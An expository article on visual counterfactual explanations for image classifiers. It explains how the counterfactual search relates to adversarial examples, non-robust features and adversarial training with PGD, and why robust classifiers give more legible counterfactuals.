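# Visual counterfactual explanations and adversarially robust image classifiers

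## What a visual counterfactual explanation is

A visual counterfactual explanation (VCE) is an image altered so that a classifier assigns it to a different, chosen class, called the target class. It shows what would have to change in the original image for the classifier to choose that class, and so what the classifier's decision depends on. Researchers use VCEs mainly to inspect neural networks, whose millions of internal numbers nobody can read directly. The main obstacle is that a plain search for a VCE usually just adds noise too faint for people to see. Classifiers that withstand tiny manipulations of their input tend to give much more legible results.

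Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, searched for the change that would make a classifier label a photograph of a cougar as a cheetah. The classifier had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The search altered pixel values, within a fixed limit, to maximise the classifier's confidence in "cheetah". If comparing the two pictures shows changes on the coat, where cheetahs differ from cougars, the classifier probably relies on the animal. Changes in the grass suggest a flaw, because the classifier seems to be relying on the background.

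The more familiar tool is a heat map (also called a saliency or attribution map), which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the decision. A heat map of the cougar might highlight the flank without showing whether its colour, outline or lack of spots mattered, whereas a VCE shows an altered flank. A VCE can also probe a class absent from the picture. Boreiko and colleagues started from a photograph of a coral reef to examine what their classifier associated with "white shark". In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) add that heat maps are hard to act on, citing user studies in which heat maps helped people judge a model's decisions no better than the nearest training examples did.

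The idea came from law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to give people useful explanations of automated decisions without describing how the system works internally. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because they earn £30,000, and that it would have agreed at £45,000. They also pointed out a limit that applies to images. A counterfactual shows that the decision depends on the attributes it changes, but it doesn't show that the other attributes are irrelevant, because another counterfactual might have changed them.

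### Confidence, gradients and distances

To a classifier, an image x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. From this list the network computes one score per class, the logit f_k(x), and picks the class with the highest. The softmax function turns logits into confidences that add up to 1:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

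Logits of 2 for cougar, 1 for cheetah and 0 for coral reef become confidences of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The gradient of the cheetah confidence with respect to the image is another list of 150,528 numbers, each giving how fast that confidence rises as one pixel value rises. A search can therefore keep the network fixed and raise the cheetah confidence by changing the image in small steps along the gradient, without testing pixels one by one.

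It also needs a measure of how far the picture has moved. The usual family is the l_p distance:

‖x − z‖_p = (Σ_i |x_i − z_i|^p)^(1/p)

For p = 1 this is the sum of all changes, for p = 2 the ordinary straight-line distance, and for p = ∞ the largest single change. Three grey pixels are enough to see the difference:

| Change to the three pixels | l_1 | l_2 | l_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
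| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

The two changes are equally large in l_1, but the spread-out one is much smaller in l_2 and smaller still in l_∞. A smaller p thus favours changes concentrated on few pixels. On ImageNet, Boreiko and colleagues allowed an l_2 distance of 12, which is enough to move 144 of an image's 150,528 values across their whole range, or to move all of them by 0.03.

### Two forms of the search

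Wachter and colleagues put closeness and the change of decision into one sum and looked for the x′ that makes it smallest:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output they want, d is a distance, and λ sets the weight given to reaching the target relative to keeping the change small. They solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′. Boreiko and colleagues restate this for image classifiers as a classification loss, such as −log p_k(x′) for target class k, plus λ times the distance. Moving λ to the distance term only reverses its effect, so a large λ now keeps the image close to the original.

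Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, fix the allowed change in advance instead. For a target class t and a budget ε they look for the image z that solves

maximise p_t(z), subject to ‖x − z‖_2 ≤ ε and every value of z between 0 and 1

The last condition ensures that z is a displayable image. Boreiko and colleagues use this form, with other distances, arguing that λ has no direct interpretation. It weights a loss against a distance, so one can't tell from λ = 0.1 how different the image will look. The same λ may also permit a large change in one image and hardly any in another, depending on how steeply the loss falls. The budget ε directly limits the distance from the original image, so using the same ε for two classifiers allows the same size of change and makes their results easier to compare.

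The budget form will use all of ε even when half would flip the decision, so it does not look for the smallest change that would. To approximate that change, one runs the search at several budgets and notes where the decision flips. Augustin and colleagues show series from ε = 0.5 to ε = 3 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Boreiko and colleagues think users should ideally set the budget themselves, since some images need only a subtle change and others need a new colour or shape. A budget can also be too small for any answer. When they tried to turn a paddle into a bearskin (the tall fur cap), no distance measure gave a meaningful picture within the budget.

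The target can also be the class the classifier already predicts. The search then shows what would increase the classifier's confidence, which is most useful when the prediction is wrong. Augustin and colleagues took a photograph of a dog that every classifier in their comparison had misclassified and ran the search twice, once towards "dog" and once towards the wrongly predicted class. The first search shows what the classifier missed in the photograph, and the second shows what it used as evidence for the wrong class.

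### What counts as a good counterfactual

In a review of 39 papers, most of them on tables of data or images, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, collected the properties that researchers ask for. Four matter most for images:

- Validity: the classifier really does assign the changed input to the target class.
- Closeness or sparsity: the change is small, or touches few things.
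- Realism: the result resembles the data from which the classifier learned.
- Actionability: someone could carry out the change. Advice to a loan applicant to become ten years younger fails here.

Actionability makes much less sense for photographs, because the subject of a photograph, such as a cougar, isn't trying to be classified as something else, such as a cheetah. The user still learns how to influence the decision, and a developer who finds the classifier relying on the wrong features can repair it.

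The other criteria can conflict with each other. Verma and colleagues draw a data point with two routes across the decision boundary. The shorter route gives a closer counterfactual but ends in a region with no training data, while the longer one stays among realistic cases. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a face that a classifier puts almost exactly between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest change that flips the decision may be a faint mixture of changes to unrelated pixels. Clearly changing the mouth and leaving the rest alone is a larger change, but a person understands it at once. The closest counterfactual may therefore not be the sparsest, although many papers treat closeness and sparsity as one criterion. Sparsity can also refer to either pixels or recognisable features. *Diffusion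 Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025), for instance, measures it by counting how many of 40 facial attributes change.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

A changed image can fully satisfy validity and closeness without explaining anything. An adversarial example, for instance, is an image changed so slightly that people see the same content, yet the classifier changes its decision. Wachter and colleagues noticed that methods for finding such images already compute counterfactuals "by a different name". They concluded that a counterfactual must come from a possible world, and that this requirement matters at least as much as closeness to the original.

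Augustin and colleagues define adversarial examples precisely using a threat model, the set T(x) of changed images that a classifier should withstand. T(x) is usually an l_p ball, meaning every image within a given distance of x. An adversarial example is any image in T(x) that the classifier gets wrong but an ideal observer would still assign to the original class without hesitation. The definition needs the observer because, if the radius is large enough, a search of T(x) can produce images with visible features of another class. These are not adversarial examples, since their true class has changed or become doubtful.

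Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right when an attacker may replace each one with the worst image in T(x). On CIFAR-10, with an l_2 radius of 0.5, Augustin and colleagues' ordinary classifier scored 96.2% on clean images and 0.0% on attacked ones. Spread evenly, a change of that size moves each of an image's 3,072 values by less than 0.01. Their adversarially trained classifier (trained on the worst changes found instead of on clean images) scored 90.8% on clean images and 70.4% on attacked ones. Measured robust accuracies are upper bounds, because the test may miss some successful attacks. Augustin and colleagues combined four attack methods to keep the bound tight.

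### Making confidences comparable

The caption under a VCE usually gives the classifier's confidence in the target class. Raw confidences are not comparable between classifiers, because one network may be right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, and another 97% of the time. Temperature calibration removes most of this discrepancy by dividing all logits by one number T before the softmax. This lowers the highest confidence if T is above 1 and raises it if T is below 1. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too.

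To choose T, Augustin and colleagues group held-out images by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size, and they choose the T that minimises it. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was overconfident, and setting T = 1.61 cut the error from 4.8% to 0.7%. A robust classifier, also trained to give low confidence on images outside the ten classes, was very underconfident on ordinary photographs, and setting T = 0.43 cut its error from 26.1% to 4.6%. For the cougar logits above, the top confidence is 0.55 with T = 1.61 and 0.90 with T = 0.43. The correction holds on average for images like those in the held-out set, but may not hold for other kinds of images.

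### Scoring realism

Validity is easy to count. For realism most papers use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A fixed, separately trained network converts every real image and every generated image into a list of features. Each set is then summarised by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, and the score is

FID = ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² + Tr(Σ_1 + Σ_2 − 2(Σ_1Σ_2)^(1/2))

A lower score is better. The score was designed for programs that generate images from scratch, but the search for a counterfactual starts from a real photograph. A method that changes nothing therefore returns real photographs and gets the best score. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* even compares the input images with their own counterfactuals, so doing nothing would score exactly zero.

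Boreiko and colleagues therefore compute FID twice. For the in-distribution (ID) score, they start from 10,000 test images, and the target is the class that an ensemble of the compared classifiers ranks second. For the out-distribution (OD) score on ImageNet, they start from two collections of difficult images: ImageNet-O, whose images belong to none of the training classes, and ImageNet-A, whose images belong to training classes but tend to be misclassified. The target is the class that the ensemble picks. These images start far from the training data, so a method that barely changes them scores badly.

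| Classifier | Distance in the search | ID | OD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained with random noise | l_2 | 10.3 | 50.7 | 30.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained inside and outside the classes | l_2 | 12.2 | 26.0 | 19.1 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | l_1.5 | 9.4 | 50.3 | 29.8 |
| ImageNet, robust | l_1.5 | 6.9 | 22.6 | 14.8 |

The noise-trained network has the best ID score of the seven CIFAR-10 classifiers compared, but its counterfactuals hardly alter the image and show little of the target class, which shows up in its OD score. On ImageNet, the ordinary network ranks just behind the robust one if only ID scores are used. Boreiko and colleagues consider the average of the ID and OD scores the best guide to quality, based on their own inspection of the images.

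Even a repaired FID measures how natural the images look, which is not quite the purpose of an explanation. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argue that an ugly counterfactual is worth more than a beautiful one if only the ugly one correctly reveals the features the classifier uses. In the 2026 paper, Bender and colleagues drop FID and l_p distances. They object that FID scores a set of images rather than a single explanation, and that l_p distances favor faint edits scattered over the whole image. They instead check whether a second, separately trained classifier also changes its decision, though they concede that a noise pattern able to fool both classifiers would pass.

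It is doubtful that any such score tracks human opinion well. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals and compared the ratings with seven standard metrics, including sparsity and closeness. The correlations were generally weak and varied between data sets, and combining several metrics did not reliably help. The counterfactuals concerned tabular data on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, so the result applies to images only by analogy. The study also had at most 30 counterfactuals per data set, so it could reliably detect only strong correlations.

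## Why the search returns noise on an ordinary classifier

In a targeted adversarial attack, the attacker decides in advance which wrong class the classifier should choose. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, produce such attacks by looking for the image x′ that solves

minimise L(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the classifier's loss for the target class t, usually −log p_t(x′). Minimising it is the same as maximising the target confidence, so this is the budget form of the VCE search that Augustin and colleagues use. The same program, run on the same photograph, can therefore produce the same picture whether the goal is to fool the classifier or to understand it.

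### Two names for one search

The other form of the search, which combines closeness and the change of decision in one sum, also closely resembles some attacks. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares Wachter and colleagues' search with two standard attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the distance plus a penalty for missing the target. DeepFool approximates the classifier by a linear one, steps to the nearest point where the approximation's decision changes, and repeats until the classifier's own decision changes.

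If the classifier is linear to begin with, one can write the answers down. Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input, and suppose the score has to rise by m. With the squared l_2 distance, weighted by λ, Wachter and colleagues' search changes the input by

δ = m · w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

where ‖w‖ is the l_2 length of w. As λ shrinks towards zero, δ approaches m · w / ‖w‖², the shortest change that raises the score by m. DeepFool takes exactly that step when m is the rise needed to reach the decision boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack also moves along w, by a length that depends on its own weighting. All three push the input in the same direction and differ only in how far they push it.

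The resemblance also holds for nonlinear networks. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained neural networks on two tables of personal records, one about defendants released on bail and one about incomes, and ranked the inputs by how each method changed them. The rankings from Wachter and colleagues' search had average correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with those from the two attacks, where 1 means the same order.

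### Why tables of data caused less trouble

People find counterfactuals useful on this kind of data, so the shared mathematics can't by itself make them worthless. Wachter and colleagues tried their search on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from three inputs (race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score) and on another that predicts diabetes risk from eight inputs. One patient's counterfactual was a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5, and a doctor can judge whether those values make sense.

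The search produced nonsense here too, but the nonsense was easy to spot. With straight-line distance, the search gave students a race of 0.3 or −0.4, although the data contain only 0 and 1. When the researchers held race fixed, it proposed raising one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. They corrected this by allowing only 0 and 1 for race and by rescaling the distance to the spread of each variable. In an image, nonsense can't be spotted or ruled out by checking individual values, because a red value of 0.43 is just as possible as one of 0.42.

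In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) gives two more reasons. Models that use a few well-understood variables often produce more sensible outputs away from their training data. Those variables also depend on each other in simpler ways than pixels do, so changing one is less likely to create an impossible case. Tabular data still has adversarial examples. In one of Freiesleben's illustrations, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to own two more pets than she does.

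### A linear classifier with 150,528 inputs

The number of inputs matters a great deal. Take a linear classifier for colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 weights that are each either 0.01 or −0.01. Let its score be the logit of the target class minus the logit of the current class. Raising the score by 10, from −5 to +5, takes the confidence in the target from 0.7% to 99.3%. The shortest change that does this follows from the formula above:

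‖w‖ = 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.88

‖δ‖ = 10 / 3.88 ≈ 2.6

change per input = 10 / (0.01 × 150,528) ≈ 0.0066

An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255. A change of 0.0066 is 1.7 levels, which nobody would notice. Each input moves in the direction that raises the score and adds only 0.000066 to it, but the 150,528 contributions add up to 10.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each value goes up or down by 0.0066 with equal probability, most contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.026, nearly 400 times less. This is why a classifier can label a grainy photograph correctly but mislabel one altered by a fainter pattern computed from the classifier's weights.

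With eight inputs, as in the diabetes data, the weights must be much larger for the classifier to decide anything. If each had size 5, raising the score by 10 would mean changing every input by a quarter of its range, and anyone comparing the two records would see the difference.

Using a different distance doesn't make the change look more meaningful. In l_1, the smallest change that works has size 1,000 however it is spread, so the search could just as well move 1,000 values across their whole range and leave the other 99% unchanged. This would produce visible speckles instead of an invisible change across the whole image. Since all weights have the same size, the speckles could appear almost anywhere, and they would look no more like a cheetah's coat. The appearance of the change depends on the pattern in w, and ordinary training favours weights that give the right answer, whether or not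 they form a pattern that people recognise.

### From the linear example to deep networks

Augustin and colleagues show the same failure in a deep network. When they ran the targeted search on an ordinary classifier towards each of two classes, its confidence immediately became very high, but the picture gained only high-frequency noise (values that jump from one pixel to the next) and no features of either class. The changes that fool the classifier are also comparable in size. On Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's classes into broad groups such as dogs and birds, their ordinary classifier got 96.6% of clean images right, but none when an attacker could change each image by an l_2 distance of 3.5. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 0.009 per value.

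Near any image, a network behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient at that image, so many tiny changes can add up in a network too. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem this explains. Freiesleben recounts that Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity. In the same account, Tanay and Griffin argued that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples, and that these examples lie just outside the real data, close to a tilted decision boundary.

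Some of the linear picture doesn't carry over. The gradient changes as the image changes, so the search has to recompute it after every step, and noise that works on one photograph may not work on the next. Steepness can also be very uneven. In the linear example, changing one pixel's three colour values can move the score by at most 0.03. But Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, cite experiments by Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel made a network choose another class for most images.

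A large number of inputs makes invisible changes possible, but training determines how much those changes affect a network's output. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked CIFAR-10 networks with changes computed on groups of similarly trained networks. Changing an ordinary network's prediction took an average l_2 distance of 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained one. Both networks take 3,072 input values, so the difference comes from what they learned.

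### Whether the noise counts as an explanation

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) object in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* that users can't notice the noise and so get no real feedback. But the altered image still meets the requirements of validity and closeness, and several researchers have tried to say what, if anything, disqualifies it as a counterfactual explanation.

Wachter and colleagues suggested two differences between adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations. Attacks usually make small changes to many variables, whereas an explanation should change only a few. Attacked images also seem to fail the requirement that a counterfactual describe a possible world, because they lie slightly outside the space of real images. They were cautious about the second point and wanted more research into what characterises natural images before anyone relied on counterfactuals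 for images.

Browne and Swift reject both. The one-pixel attacks make the sparsest possible change, and people can see the altered pixel, but knowing about it explains nothing. In the linear example, too, a sparser distance only replaced the film with speckles. As for possible worlds, people have printed adversarial images, photographed them with cheap cameras and still fooled the classifier. Browne and Swift grant that such noise is very unlikely to arise by chance, but manipulated images are common in the real world, so it seems odd to call them impossible.

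They argue that only meaning separates the two cases. People already reason with quantities like income and body-mass index. A counterfactual showing that a hiring decision depended on race explains the decision, even though it also discredits it. The redness of one pixel has no comparable meaning, although mathematically both kinds of input are just lists of numbers. They conclude that explaining an image classifier requires finding meaning inside the network. For example, an explanation might be that the picture would have been labelled "car" if a hidden unit that usually responds to hubcaps had been more active. They admit that this example is contrived, because many hidden units have no clear meaning, such as one that researchers found responds to cats, foxes and cars.

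The diagnosis seems right, but the conclusion goes too far. A robust classifier receives the same meaningless pixels, yet the same search run on it tends to draw recognisable features of the target class. People can see meaning in the pattern of the change without knowing what any hidden unit does. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) also dispute the claim that no distance can separate explanations from attacks. They argue that a distance based on the features of robust networks can, if the search is guided well. The l_p distances discussed so far can't show whether that works, because they compare pixels one by one.

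Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by requiring that the new label be wrong. A counterfactual is the closest input that the model assigns to another class, while an adversarial example is any input within a chosen distance that the model wrongly assigns to another class. To show that the two differ, Freiesleben imagines a classifier for handwritten digits that is always right. If we start from a 3 and find the closest image that this classifier calls a 9, the image will really look like a 9. The classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same.

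On an ordinary classifier, the closest image that gets a different label is typically a noisy copy that the classifier gets wrong, so by that definition it is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. Freiesleben attributes this to the distance between images of different classes, which are separated by a vast region that training never covered. The nearest point with a different label is therefore likely to lie where the classifier is unreliable. But Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual *explanation* to be presented in a way that people can understand, and the noise fails this requirement for much the same reason that Browne and Swift give.

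Requiring the closest input also means that most VCEs aren't counterfactuals in the strict sense, because a search that uses its whole budget goes further than it needs to. Freiesleben has a sound reason for the requirement. A loan applicant who gets a merely close alternative that also changes her gender may think gender mattered when it didn't. Freiesleben accepts that looser results can still be useful explanations, but they carry the same risk, since some of the visible changes may have been unnecessary.

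The definition is hard to apply in practice because it needs a true label for every altered image. Freiesleben concedes that such labels are expensive or unknown, and some images have none, so no program can apply the test unaided.

### Adversarial examples that look realistic

Adversarial examples that look realistic are a harder case for the possible-world criterion than printed noise. Realistic images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values, and this part is called the data manifold. Zaher and colleagues cite several studies that found adversarial examples on this manifold. The usual method uses a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image. The search changes the code instead of the pixels and looks for the nearest code whose image the classifier assigns to another class. If people still see the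 original class in that image, it is an adversarial example even though it contains no strange noise.

Restricting the search to realistic images is therefore not enough to make a counterfactual an explanation. It doesn't remove the equivalence with attacks either, because an attacker can impose the same restriction just as easily. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared a counterfactual method that searches a generator's latent codes with an attack that does the same. The two methods solve the same problem if they use the same generator and may change every input. On the two tables of personal records, their changes had rank correlations of 1.00 and 0.98 for neural networks. The correlations were only 0.63 to 0.74 when a method that uses a generator was paired with one that doesn't, so requiring realism does affect which changes the search finds.

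The other two criteria also classify realistic adversarial examples differently. Suppose a slight change of pose makes a classifier label a dog as a cat. People can see and describe the change, so it meets Browne and Swift's demand for meaning. The new label is wrong, so Freiesleben would call the image adversarial. Both descriptions fit, and a developer would want to see the image because it shows a real flaw in terms they can understand. An image with a wrong label can therefore still serve as an explanation, as long as people can understand the change.

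In all this evidence, "on the manifold" means in practice that a particular generator can produce the image. Generators make mistakes, so some of these examples may be less realistic than the name suggests.

### Noise that predicts the class

So far the noise has looked like a malfunction that happens to satisfy a definition. Ilyas and colleagues give evidence that much of it consists of patterns that really do go with the target class in photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

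E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if some of that agreement survives the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. The score in the linear example could be one, since it might be reliably higher for cheetahs than for cougars, but changing every value by 0.0066 could reverse it. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so it doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over a faint pattern that predicts the class equally well.

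To find out whether adversarial noise contains such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For each training image, they chose a target class, added a small change that made an ordinary network output that class, and relabelled the image with the target. A picture of a dog with some invisible noise might be labelled "cat", for example. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

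| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence that networks learn from the noise. In that training set, every dog might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned from what people see would call dogs cats in the test and get nearly everything wrong. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%. The second figure is lower than in the original experiment but still far above guessing. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five other kinds of network on such images. The kinds that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial images made for the original network, as one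 would expect if different networks pick up the same faint patterns.

On this view, the noise may accurately reflect how the classifier works, even though people can't read it. It adds patterns that the classifier uses as evidence for "cheetah" and that do occur with cheetahs in real photographs. This further weakens the possible-world objection, since the patterns come from the real world even if their combination doesn't. It also clarifies what Browne and Swift mean by missing meaning, because the change carries information about the class but not in a form the viewer can use. Under Freiesleben's definition, the label is still wrong, because the standard is people's judgement. The formal comparison by Pawelczyk and colleagues is unaffected, because it concerns only where the searches end up, not what the changes contain.

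But the experiment covers thousands of images together, so it shows that the noise contains predictive patterns overall, not that every speck in a given picture does. Crawford and colleagues found that some adversarial images depend little on such patterns. They trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points and measured how much the adversarial change shifted those networks' average output. If the output hardly moved, they treated the change as a quirk of the one network under attack. By their loosest threshold, about 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were quirks when each value could change by 3/255, compared with 0.2% at 8/255.

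The quirks are fragile. Crawford and colleagues designed attacks to fail on the other networks, then applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to the attacked images. About 86% of the images returned to their original class, whereas about 95% of the images from a standard attack kept the target class. The network's loss also has a sharper minimum around the quirks. A counterfactual search for the smallest possible change may therefore find an accident of one training run, while a search that allows a somewhat larger change is more likely to find patterns that similar networks share. Both results are faithful to the network under study, but only the second is very informative about its training data.

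Researchers also disagree about how unreadable the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are entangled with robust features, so they may be easier to interpret than they look. A faint pattern might, for example, be a fragment of a visible shape. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) considers whether people miss the patterns because their eyesight isn't sharp enough or because they can't take in something spread across a whole image. It also asks whether people would use such features if they could see them.

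Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a classifier relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier. Cleaning up the picture afterwards, for instance with a diffusion model as Jeanneret and colleagues do, makes the change legible but may leave out some of the evidence the classifier uses. Ilyas and colleagues instead propose building human priorities into the training itself.

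Choosing better training images makes a classifier only partly robust. Ilyas and colleagues built a second training set, keeping mainly the features that a robust classifier uses, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10, the network classified 42.2% of images correctly under changes of up to 3/255 per value, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. Under changes of up to 8/255, its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues found that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, even though its training images came from a robust one.

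## How adversarial training makes the changes visible and meaningful

An ordinary training step adjusts a network's weights so that the correct class of a photograph gets a higher confidence. Adversarial training first alters the photograph to make the network as wrong as possible, within a fixed limit, and then adjusts the weights on the altered copy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one optimisation problem inside another:

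min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a training image, y is its correct class and L is the loss. S is the set of allowed changes, for example every change δ with an l_∞ length of at most ε, and E averages over the training data. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even after the attack.

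### One training step

Nobody can find the worst change exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs here. It starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the photograph and repeats

x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y)))

The sign of the gradient gives only a direction for each pixel value, so every value moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π then limits each value's total change from the original to at most ε. With an l_2 limit, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the whole change to length ε if it is longer.

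On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the attack used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2. Suppose a value is 100 in the photograph and the random start puts it at 103. If the gradient points up every time, the first two steps raise the value to 105 and then 107. The third raises it to 109, but the projection cuts it to 108, the highest value ε allows, and it stays there for the remaining steps.

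The weight update comes next. With the altered image x + δ* held fixed, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and takes an ordinary step with a small learning rate β:

θ ← θ − β · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The weight update treats the worst change, δ*, as fixed, even though it would shift as the weights shift. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, allows this shortcut if the loss is smooth and δ* is a true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily. When training returns to the same photograph, it computes a new attack against the updated weights.

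Adversarial training depends on a strong inner attack. PGD runs started from 100,000 random points around the same image reached similar final losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks won't find much worse changes. Training against a one-step attack with a large ε failed because the network adapted to that particular attack and PGD still fooled it. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image. Even the large CIFAR-10 network lost accuracy on clean images, classifying 87.3% correctly compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, its accuracy was 45.8%.

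The inner attack is much like a VCE search, except that it pushes the image away from the correct class instead of towards a chosen one. Each training step therefore produces the kind of faint noise that spoils counterfactuals on an ordinary classifier, and then makes the network less sensitive to that noise.

### A minimum distance for every counterfactual

The claim that robust classifiers' counterfactuals lie farther from the original image is separate from the claim that they show visible features of the target class. The first follows directly from the definition of robustness. If a classifier assigns class c to every image within distance ε of x, then any image it assigns to another class must be more than ε from x.

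If ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the classifier would assign x′ to c, which contradicts the choice of x′.

Therefore ‖x′ − x‖ > ε.

The proof applies to one image at a time, and only if the decision stays the same around that image. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier of Augustin and colleagues, this holds for at most the 70.4% of test images on which attacks within an l_2 radius of 0.5 failed. The other images may have a counterfactual closer than 0.5.

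The guaranteed distance is also tiny. An l_2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, or 3 on ImageNet, allows a change of only about 2 of 256 levels per color value if the change is spread evenly, so the changes in a counterfactual just beyond that radius could still be invisible.

A much larger robustness guarantee would not make a cheetah's spots appear either. Suppose the same linear classifier, with 150,528 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, gives an image a score of −50 instead of −5. The nearest point where the decision changes is now at an l_2 distance of 50 / 3.88 ≈ 12.9, so no smaller change can flip the decision. But the change that reaches this point still moves every value by the same amount, now about 8 levels, and people see it only as meaningless grain. For the change to look like the target class, training must also alter what the classifier responds to.

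### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example in which adversarial training does this. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1.

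Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature gives the right label about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03·y and a standard deviation of only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Because the mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it will favor this average over a strong feature that is wrong 5% of the time.

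An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 (an l_∞ threat model) can move each weak feature against the label. This turns the average from 0.03·y into −0.03·y, and a classifier that relies on it is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The shift would go unnoticed in any single weak feature, which varies by about 1 anyway. The same attack moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only its sign doesn't change its decision, and it keeps its 95% accuracy for every attack size ε below 1. Changing its decision requires changing the strong feature itself. If that feature is a pair of antlers, the change will be visible as antlers appearing or disappearing.

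A linear classifier is the easiest case for seeing why adversarial training ends up with the strong feature. If a feature's average agreement with the label is m, a weight of size w on it adds w·m to the correct class's score on average, but also lets the attacker subtract w·ε. With ε = 0.06, each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.03 and lets the attacker subtract 0.06, so the classifier does better without that feature. Each unit of weight on the strong feature adds 0.90, and the attacker can still subtract only 0.06.

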